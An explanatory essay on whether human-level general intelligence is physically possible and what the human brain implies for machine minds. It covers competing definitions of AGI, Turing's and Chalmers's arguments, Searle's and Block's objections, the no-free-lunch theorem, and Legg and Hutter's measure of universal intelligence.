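# Is human-level general intelligence physically possible, and what does human cognition imply for machine minds?

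## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A machine with human-level general intelligence could learn and do the range of mental work that people do, about as well as people do it. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since at least 1950 over whether such a machine is possible. That year, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether it could pass for a person in written conversation. The human brain has been the main evidence throughout the debate. Brains are made of ordinary matter and they think, so many people conclude that other arrangements of matter could think too. Some also conclude, from how much people differ in ability, that minds far abler than any person's may be possible.

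People who argue about these conclusions agree on most of the facts. Few of them dispute that brain damage can destroy the ability to reason, or that some people score far above others on mental tests. They disagree about what these facts imply, and some of the disagreement is about what words mean. Someone who calls a thinking machine impossible may mean that the laws of nature rule it out, or only that no engineer will ever build one, and may have in mind a machine that matches an ordinary adult or one that surpasses Einstein. Public claims seldom make the meaning clear. In September 2026, the head of the chip maker Nvidia and the president of the AI company OpenAI suggested that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither had given a definition or a test.

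### Three senses of "possible"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences about what cannot be the case, each true for a different reason. Nobody can be both married and a bachelor, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a fast enough plane. No law of physics rules out that last journey, since a spacecraft in low orbit covers the same distance in about twelve minutes.

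The aeroplane shows how the three senses of "possible" differ. In 1700, a machine that carried people through the air was logically possible, since its description contained no contradiction. It was also physically possible, meaning that the laws of physics permitted it, whether or not anyone could build it. The laws that keep an airliner up today also held in 1700, though nobody understood them well enough to design one. But an aeroplane was not yet feasible, because nobody had an engine light and powerful enough or knew how to control a wing. The Wright brothers did not fly until 1903.

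Something is feasible if people could engineer it with the knowledge, time and resources they could obtain. A claim about feasibility needs to specify a period, while a claim about physical possibility does not. Aeroplanes were physically possible in 1700, but nobody alive then could have built one, and their descendants could.

Whatever is feasible is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible, but the reverse is not true in either case. The description of a perpetual-motion machine contains no contradiction, but the machine would violate the conservation of energy. A computer the size of a planet might violate no physical law and still never get built. So a proof that physics permits a thinking machine would not show whether building one takes ten years or ten million, and failed attempts to build one would be weak evidence that physics forbids it.

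In everyday speech, "possible" also has a use that causes confusion here. "It's possible that machines will think" often means only that the speaker cannot rule it out. Philosophers call this epistemic possibility, and it concerns what someone knows. A person may be unsure whether physics permits thinking machines even though the answer is already fixed.

### General intelligence and the human level

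General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. How broad an intelligence is and how well it performs are separate matters. In the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science writer George Musser gives the pocket calculator as an example of superhuman ability in a narrow field. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate. A "human-level" system can do the range of cognitive tasks that people do, about as well as people do them.

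Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a machine with general intelligence, but its meaning has never been stable. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud about systems that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, a co-author of the 2026 paper, coined the term independently in 2001, before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Dozens of definitions have followed, and three of them show why the choice matters.

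*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total score, and measures them by adapting the tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can therefore mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

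OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, whether a system can recall the plot of a film after a week matters only to the extent that some job depends on it.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade systems by performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold. A "competent" AGI, their second level, must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They also place other people's definitions on this scale. They put the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the chatbots of that year were already general enough to count, at the first level. They put Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, at the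 second level and OpenAI's at the fourth, so a machine could be an AGI by Legg's definition and still fall well short of OpenAI's.

The differences between the definitions matter more because AI abilities have turned out to be very uneven. A machine could meet one definition years before it meets another. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, observes that if abilities had risen smoothly from mouse to chimpanzee to human, a machine might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time.

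Much of the spread comes from the choice of people for the comparison. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's English prose with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A program that reads X-rays would be close to useless if it were just above the fiftieth percentile of school leavers, but a hospital could use one just above the fiftieth percentile of radiologists.

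A larger gap separates matching one person from matching everybody at once. Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not mean the combined knowledge of all educated people. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen takes the same view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that current language models qualify. He told Erika Johnson, who summarised the essay for the University of California, that many people suppose an AGI must know everything and solve every problem, "but no individual human can do that". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) records a more demanding definition, on which an AGI must be better than the smartest humans at every human cognitive skill.

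The difference affects what we can infer from the human brain. The brain is proof that something with one person's abilities can exist, but not that anything can outperform people at most paid work, since no human being does that. A good surgeon, for example, usually can't fly an airliner. To infer that OpenAI's machine is possible, we need a further premise, perhaps that a system able to learn any one job could go on to learn the rest. We don't need such a premise for a machine that matches the well-educated adult in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

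Some writers object to calling human-level intelligence "general". *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that people are not general intelligences, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects several definitions of AGI for the same reason. Here, "general" means roughly as broad as human ability, however broad that is.

Most definitions also leave out consciousness. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really would have a mind and understand things. Morris and colleagues set Searle's question aside because researchers have no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine, and they define AGI by what a system can do. They also leave out physical skill, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen as one test of AGI. A machine could therefore have general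 intelligence, in the sense used here, without feeling anything or having a body.

### Computation and the Turing machine

A computation turns one string of symbols into another by following fixed rules one step at a time, with each step simple enough to carry out without any understanding. A child who adds two long numbers column by column is carrying out a computation, and so is a pocket calculator. The same computation can be carried out in different materials, such as ink on paper, brass gears or silicon chips, though some are much faster than others.

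Turing made the idea exact in 1936. His imaginary machine has a tape, divided into squares that each hold one symbol or a blank, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each pair of state and symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state, or else an instruction to stop. For example, a simple machine that adds one to a binary number starts at the right-hand digit. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves left; if it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the next digit to 1, leaving 1100 (twelve).

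Turing then proved that one such machine can imitate any other whose table is written on its tape. An ordinary computer is a universal machine of this kind, except that its memory is finite. The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can work out anything a person could work out by following rules with pencil and paper. The *physical* Church–Turing thesis is a separate, bolder claim that Turing's proof does not establish, namely that a computer could simulate any physical system to any desired accuracy.

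A Turing machine has as much tape and time as it needs, so showing that one could do a task shows very little about real computers, which might need longer than the age of the universe to do it. There are also tasks that no Turing machine can do. Turing showed that none can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. People who think that brains outdo computers often start from limits of this sort.

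### *g*, IQ and the standard deviation

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as arithmetic and puzzles with shapes. Statisticians can look for a single hidden quantity that accounts for as much as possible of what the scores have in common, weighting each test by how closely it tracks the rest. They call this common factor *g*. The correlation between scores is well established, but there is still disagreement about what *g* is. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports the view of the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan and many others that such tests only capture the values and conditions of a particular culture and time.

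Psychologists use *g* to describe how people differ, whereas the "general" in AGI refers to the range of things one mind can learn to do. The two are easy to confuse. If everyone had exactly the same mind, there would be no differences to correlate and so no *g*, but each person could still learn chess, French and plumbing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that, surprisingly, AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the literature on human testing.

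The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread. To calculate it, one takes each score's distance from the mean, squares it, averages the squares and takes the square root. In a bell-shaped distribution about 68% of cases lie within one SD of the mean and about 95% within two. An IQ score uses this to state a person's rank in a population:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (number of SDs above the mean)

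A person one standard deviation above the mean has an IQ of 115 and scores higher than about 84% of the population. A person with an IQ of 130 scores higher than about 98%. About one person in 740 reaches 145, and about one in 30,000 reaches 160, if scores still follow the bell curve that far out. IQ scores are ranks, so an IQ of 150 does not mean 50% more intelligence than an IQ of 100.

### The two inferences

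The existence argument is that human brains are physical systems that produce general intelligence, so a machine that produces it is physically possible too. The variation argument is that people differ widely in mental ability, so ability far above any person's is possible.

The existence argument and the variation argument can each succeed if the other fails. Suppose a machine can do everything a brain does, but the ablest people are already close to the best any mind can manage. Then the existence argument is sound and the variation argument is not, and machines could match the ablest people but not go much beyond them. Or suppose living nerve cells do something no machine can reproduce. Then the existence argument fails, but changes to human genes might still produce people far abler than anyone who has lived. Someone who expects machines far abler than any person, and who reasons only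 from these two facts about human beings, needs both arguments.

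## The argument from the human brain to a thinking machine

The existence argument has three premises:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. Their brains produce it by physical processes.
3. Whatever one physical system does, a system that someone built could also do.

If all three premises are true, a built system with general intelligence is physically possible. Few people would deny the first, since "general" here means roughly as broad as human ability. The other two are open to dispute, and how much they prove depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

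The weakest conclusion is that some physical system is generally intelligent. It follows from the first two premises alone, and anyone who accepts them has met billions of examples, or at least a few hundred. A stronger conclusion is that an artefact could be generally intelligent, and this needs the third premise. The strongest is that a digital computer could be. The third premise does not stretch that far, because a computer is only one kind of built thing. A mechanical pump can stand in for a heart, but a computer simulation of a heart moves no blood. To get from artefacts in general to computers, we need two more premises:

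4. A computer could simulate a brain's processes closely enough to respond as a person would.
5. A system that responds as an intelligent person would is thereby intelligent.

### Evidence that brains produce intelligence

The best evidence for the second premise comes from cases in which something changes the brain and thinking changes with it. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who for years had said little except "tan", though he seemed to understand what people told him. Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe, and other patients who had lost their speech had damage in much the same place. In 1953 an American surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could still reason and hold a conversation, and he scored above average on an IQ test, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events for the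 rest of his life.

Anaesthetics have a broader, reversible effect. Propofol, a common one, attaches to proteins on nerve cells and makes the cells less likely to fire. As the dose rises, a patient answers more slowly and then stops answering. The patient's abilities return as the drug wears off. Electrical stimulation can be more precise. From the 1930s, the Canadian neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on epilepsy patients who were awake and touched the surface of the brain with an electrode. Touching one spot made a hand move, while touching another left the patient unable to name a familiar object in a picture until Penfield took the electrode away.

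A dualist can accept all these findings. René Descartes held that a nonphysical mind acts on the body through the brain, so a damaged brain would hamper the mind much as a broken piano hampers a pianist. William James argued in 1898 that the brain might transmit thought rather than produce it. Penfield leaned towards dualism late in life, partly because his electrode had never made a patient believe or decide anything.

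Brain damage often removes part of a person's thinking as well as its expression, which is a problem for the comparison of the brain to a piano played by the mind. Some patients can no longer recognise faces but still recognise objects, and others lose much of what they knew about animals but keep what they knew about tools. A dualist may reply that the mind needs the brain for those jobs too, but with each such reply the dualist concedes that another part of intelligence depends on the brain. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) compared this process to peeling an onion. We explain one function of the mind mechanically, strip it off as not the "real" mind, find another underneath, and may end with a skin that has nothing in it. He did not claim that the comparison proved anything.

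Many dualists accept the second premise. The philosopher David Chalmers is sympathetic to the view that consciousness is something beyond the physical, but he thinks the evidence favours a mechanical brain. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) explains that to block the argument, a dualist has to hold both that non-physical processes affect what people do and that nobody could imitate those processes or create them artificially. If the first claim were true, some nerve cells would fire when physics alone would not cause them to. Nobody has found such a cell, though no one has tracked every event in a working human brain, and Chalmers does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

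### From brains to artefacts

The third premise rests on the fact that the laws of physics apply to an object regardless of who or what assembled it. A growing child's body builds a brain out of food. If a technician could put the same atoms into the same arrangement, the result would do the same things. Chemists once had a similar dispute over whether only living things could make the substances found in living bodies. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made one of these substances, urea, in his laboratory.

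An ability depends on a system's present state, not on how it reached that state. A woman may have needed ten years of lessons to learn French, but she speaks it now because of the state of her brain, and a copy in the same state would speak it too. Some other properties do depend on history. For example, a coin made today can't be a genuine Roman coin, however exact the copy.

Even Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that a program could think, accepts this step. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he asks whether a man-made machine could think and answers "obviously, yes", provided that it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours. He adds that a machine using other chemical principles might also think, but that only research could tell us.

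The middle conclusion may be too easy to reach. Turing wanted to allow every kind of engineering in his thinking machines but exclude people "born in the usual manner". But he noticed that a biologist might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell. He wrote that this would be a great feat, but that nobody would call it building a thinking machine. Partly for this reason, he allowed only digital computers, which made his claim much harder to defend.

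### Turing's case for computers

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The interrogator has to work out which is which, and the man tries to mislead him. Then a computer takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before.

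Turing thought a computer might do well because computers are universal. With enough storage and speed, a computer can imitate any machine that jumps between definite states, as a light switch approximately does.

Turing admitted that the nervous system does not work in discrete steps. A small error in the information about the size of one nerve impulse might make a large difference to the next. He answered with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that used continuously varying quantities. Asked for the value of π, it would give an answer that was slightly off. A digital computer could not predict exactly which answer, but it could choose at random between values from 3.12 to 3.16, with the middle value most likely, and the interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. The fourth premise is therefore weaker than it may sound, since a computer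 that imitates a person only has to make a remark that such a person might well have made, not predict that person's actual next remark.

Turing considered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. One, from mathematical logic, concerns whether brains can do things that computers cannot, and some of the others concern the premises of the argument here. The theological objection was that thinking belongs to an immortal soul, which God gives to people and not to machines. Turing replied that this seemed to limit God's power. If God could give a soul to an elephant with an improved brain, he could presumably give one to a machine, and building that machine would be no more irreverent than having children. Turing was not much impressed by theological arguments on either side, but his reply shows that belief in souls is not enough to rule out thinking machines.

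Another objection was that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers what a person should do in every situation, such as when red and green traffic lights come on together. Turing agreed that no such set of rules exists. But a rule that a person follows, such as stopping at a red light, is different from a law of nature that describes how a body behaves. The second premise depends only on laws of nature, and the lack of complete rules of conduct is not evidence against those laws.

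Ada Lovelace wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, since people rarely foresee all the consequences of their own instructions. Others told him that a machine would never be kind, have a sense of humour or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which had very little storage and did one job.

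Turing found the objection from telepathy quite strong. He believed that the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming", and he rightly saw that if it was real, the idea that our bodies simply follow laws of physics like the known ones would be among the first ideas we had to abandon. Later investigators could not reliably reproduce the results, so the objection is no longer persuasive, but it is a good example of what evidence against the second premise would look like.

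Turing admitted in 1950 that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", but he gave one in a BBC radio talk the following May. *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951) argued that if real brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. This is the strongest form of the existence argument, and Turing listed the assumptions that a listener could reasonably challenge. What matters about the thing being imitated must be the information it gives out, as with a calculator, rather than the physical work it does, as with a bulldozer. A simulated accountant might therefore do the accounts, though a simulated heart couldn't pump a patient's blood. The thing's behaviour must also be predictable by calculation, at least in principle, and the computer must be big enough and fast enough. He guessed that a computer would need at least a hundred times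 the storage of the Manchester machine, one of the first electronic computers.

He was also careful about feasibility. In the same talk, he said that programming a computer to behave like a brain was like trying to write a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, without enough paper and with nobody knowing what to write.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers put the argument into a form in which critics would have to choose a premise to reject. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. By emulating a brain he means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly how it behaves. His argument runs:

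- The human brain is a machine.
- Before long, we will be able to emulate it.
- If we emulate it, the result will be AI.
- So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways, as the parts of a kidney do. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using an ability they have to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. Without the phrase "absent defeaters", such a war would make the conclusion false for a reason unrelated to the nature of machines. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent AI as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. He concedes that the line between a defeater and a lack of ability is sometimes blurry. If an emulation needed more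 electricity than the world could spare, we could describe that as either.

This argument has a stronger conclusion than Turing's, since it predicts that people will succeed. Chalmers gives two reasons for the second premise, which is a claim about feasibility. The first is that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as we like, which amounts to the physical Church–Turing thesis. The second is that biologists are steadily getting better at understanding and simulating living things, with no limit in sight. The first reason, if true, supports only physical possibility, because simulating every atom in a brain might need a computer that nobody could ever build. The prediction therefore depends on the second reason, which is an extrapolation. Someone who doubts that extrapolation can still accept that a thinking computer is physically possible.

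In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered critics from a symposium of 26 articles. Several thought that an AI would lack something crucial to human intelligence, such as understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that the argument does not depend on what intelligence consists of. If a body and a culture matter, engineers can give the machine a robot body and others to interact with, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, objected that the designers of a system more intelligent than people would need complete knowledge of their own minds. Chalmers replied that someone could copy a brain by brute force and work out the theory afterwards.

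Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate in the time allowed. Chalmers replied with what he called seat-of-the-pants estimates. Simulating individual cells and their connections well would take until the end of this century, adding whatever else matters inside neurons would take another century, and adding bodies and surroundings would take a third. In the same reply, he made emulation his main argument and demoted another, that people could produce intelligence because evolution did, to a secondary role.

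Chalmers argues that even if the brain does something no computer can do, an artificial system could use the same process, whatever it is. This supports the claim that some kind of machine could think, but not that a digital computer could.

### Searle's room

The most famous objection is to the fifth premise, that a system which responds intelligently is thereby intelligent. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, identifying them only by their shapes. The people outside call what they pass in "questions" and what he passes out "answers", though he doesn't know this. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer that runs these rules as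 a program would have nothing that Searle lacks, so he concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

Researchers in Berkeley told Searle that he was only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and scratch paper, did understand Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. But if one head can contain two systems, the English speaker's failure to understand Chinese does not show that the other system fails too. Searle answered that the second system would know only that one squiggle follows another. But that is how the rules look to the man carrying them out, and Searle's critics never claimed that the man understood Chinese. Our intuitions about the case may also be unreliable, because anyone following such rules by hand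 would need an absurdly long time to answer a single question.

The reply that matters most for Chalmers's argument concerns a program that simulates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds with a man who opens and shuts valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces the right answers, but Searle finds it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the power of real brain tissue to produce understanding. He does not say what gives brain tissue this power, so we have no test for whether silicon has it too.

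Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. His argument is therefore no objection to the fourth premise, and it gives no reason to expect that a computer would do any intellectual job worse than a person.

### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block attacked the fifth premise in another way. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he asks us to imagine a list of every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which at least one party talks sense. The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour. A large team of programmers puts the whole list on tape, perhaps with the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. It does the same after each new sentence. The machine would pass any hour-long conversation test,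 but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. We already judge people this way. He describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until we learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

I find the example convincing as a point about the meaning of the word, but the machine could not exist.

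A person typing sixty words a minute produces 3,600 words in an hour. Suppose, very conservatively, that a conversation can go only two ways after every ten words. That gives 360 branching points and 2³⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁸, possible conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A machine that stored every one of these conversations is logically possible, but there is not enough matter to build it. Any physically possible machine that held such a conversation would have to work out its replies in a way that needs less storage.

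Block also doesn't think that a machine must work as we do. He says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent merely because they process information differently, and he allows that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own. A brain emulation would go through the same steps as the brain it copied, rather than look up replies in a stored list. His example therefore refutes the fifth premise as a definition of intelligence, but it is a much weaker objection to the claim that a working emulation would be intelligent.

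### Outputs, consciousness and the replacement of neurons

Chalmers responds to both objections by measuring intelligence, for the purposes of his argument, entirely by the outputs a system produces or would produce. If machines produced the outputs of a superb scientist, they would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. A vaccine, for example, works equally well whether a person or a machine designed it. This response addresses what the machine can do and sets aside whether it has a mind, so it does not refute Searle, and Chalmers does not claim that it does.

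Most of what Searle says the room lacks, such as a grasp of what words mean, belongs to the first question. So does consciousness, the fact that it feels like something to see red or have a toothache. Consciousness is separate from intelligence in the sense of ability, and many animals that can't do algebra presumably feel pain.

Chalmers thinks a faithful emulation would be conscious, and in the 1990s he defended this with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the old neurons did, until the whole brain is silicon. Because the chips pass on the same signals, the muscles receive the same commands throughout, and the person behaves as before. If the person's experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would have made the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded slowly,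 the person would at some stage sincerely report seeing bright red while experiencing only a dull pink, with nothing wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe and concludes that the experience would most likely stay the same.

Searle disagreed. In 1992 he described a patient whose experience shrinks as chips replace parts of his brain, and who hears his own voice calmly say that he can see while he is going blind. Chalmers finds fading experience strange but grants that it is logically possible. He also says the thought experiment shows at most that silicon and biological brains with the same organisation are on a par, without explaining why either should be conscious.

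If intelligence means ability, the existence argument holds without settling this, because the patient's behaviour stays the same even in Searle's version. The argument does require a chip or program that can do everything a neuron does for the neurons around it.

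## How general human intelligence is, and how much of it lies in the brain

The first premise of the existence argument, that people have general intelligence, leaves open how broad human ability is. Some AI researchers think people are specialists who cannot see which abilities they lack. The physicist David Deutsch thinks a person can understand anything that can be understood. It also matters how much of this ability comes from the brain itself. Every brain we know to be generally intelligent grew up among other people, and most of its abilities may come from them.

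### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 David Wolpert proved that, averaged over every possible problem, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other, or better than guessing. This result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, seems to rule out general intelligence.

Suppose the mushrooms come in three sizes, and each size is either safe or poisonous, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patches. Two learners find out whether the small and medium mushrooms are safe, then guess about the large ones. One always guesses that large mushrooms are like medium ones, and the other always guesses the opposite.

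| Small | Medium | Large | Guess "same as medium" | Guess "opposite of medium" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| safe | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
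| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight patches. A cleverer learner would do no better, because whatever it learns about the small and medium mushrooms, two patches remain possible, and the large mushrooms are safe in one and poisonous in the other.

The average gives all eight patches equal weight, but in our world they are not equally likely. If the mushrooms all belong to one species, they are probably all safe or all poisonous. Then only two of the eight patches are likely, and the learner who guesses "same" is right in both.

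Real problems have a lot of structure of this kind. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure structure by how far data can be compressed, meaning how short a program could print it. Almost no random data can be compressed, since at most one in 512 of the strings of 0s and 1s of a given length can be shortened by ten digits or more. The real datasets they tested shrank a great deal. They also trained a type of neural network designed to recognise pictures on tables of figures, on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged into the shape of an image. These "images" contained no edges or objects, but the network could still learn from them. A learner that prefers simple patterns can therefore do well in very different fields.

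A version of the theorem covers search, such as looking for the lowest point in a landscape. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all search methods do equally well on a set of equally likely landscapes only if every way of shuffling a landscape's heights among its locations gives a landscape that is also in the set. A set of real hills doesn't meet this condition, because shuffling a hillside's heights produces a field of random spikes.

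But Wolpert pointed out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that knowing our world has structure does not tell us which learner suits it. Averaged over all possible landscapes, walking downhill is no better a way to find low ground than walking uphill. Walking downhill works only where the land has the right shape. A learner's assumptions have to match the problems it meets, and human assumptions presumably match ours because evolution and experience shaped them here. The theorem therefore allows a learner that is good at nearly every problem it is likely to meet in our world, though not one that is good at every conceivable problem.

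### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to measure generality without taking human beings as the standard. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

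Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions, such as a person or a program.
- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. A maze or a game of chess would count.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
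- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. It halves with every extra digit, so an environment with a ten-digit description gets a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a twenty-digit description gets about a millionth.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment a computer could simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to this measure, because it gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones. An agent that looks for simple patterns will therefore tend to score well.

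Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score very badly on Legg and Hutter's measure. Chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records how much reward each action has brought and usually repeats the best one. The top scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs up every computable environment it might be in and every future that might follow. No computer could run it. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. They thought some learning programs might not score far below people, because much of the brain deals with information from human sense organs.

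The formula has a serious problem, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and Legg and Hutter did not specify one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a perverse enough choice of language makes AIXI score close to the minimum, and that for any computable agent, some choice makes it score close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the preference for simplicity on which the weights depend. Still, once we fix a sensible language, the formula gives a definite meaning to the idea of a mind more general than ours. It does not show whether anyone could build such a mind, since the agent at the top of the scale cannot exist.

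### LeCun, Hassabis and Chollet

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly because they cannot hold enough possible continuations in memory.

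Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. As The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, so in theory it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

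LeCun and three colleagues answered him two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by comparison with other people, since it is not hard to write a program that beats him. They also doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, but argue that it would make little difference even if it were, because people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a minute fraction of all possible problems.

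Neither people nor any machine that could be built can learn most of the possible rules for sorting things into groups. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white pictures measuring ten dots by ten. An arbitrary rule that sorted them into two groups would need a separate entry for each picture, and all the computers on Earth together could not store one such rule. If this limit makes people narrow, then every possible machine is narrow too, and the word no longer distinguishes one mind from another.

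Hassabis's argument has the opposite weakness. A laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, but it learns nothing without software. The hard part of learning is coming up with the right program, and a machine that can run any program can't necessarily do that.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) takes a position between these two, and I think it is the most useful of the three. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved to run on the African savanna, but people also climb Everest and swim the English Channel. Even a very fit person, though, could not cope with the surface of Venus. Chollet argues that human thinking also extends well beyond the problems that shaped it, but has limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse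 than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. They can solve puzzles that involve packing flat shapes, but they struggle with solid shapes and cannot solve four-dimensional versions at all.

Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree. It depends on the range of tasks someone has in mind and on how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills within that range. He thinks machines might eventually match people across the human range of tasks and then learn more efficiently than people do.

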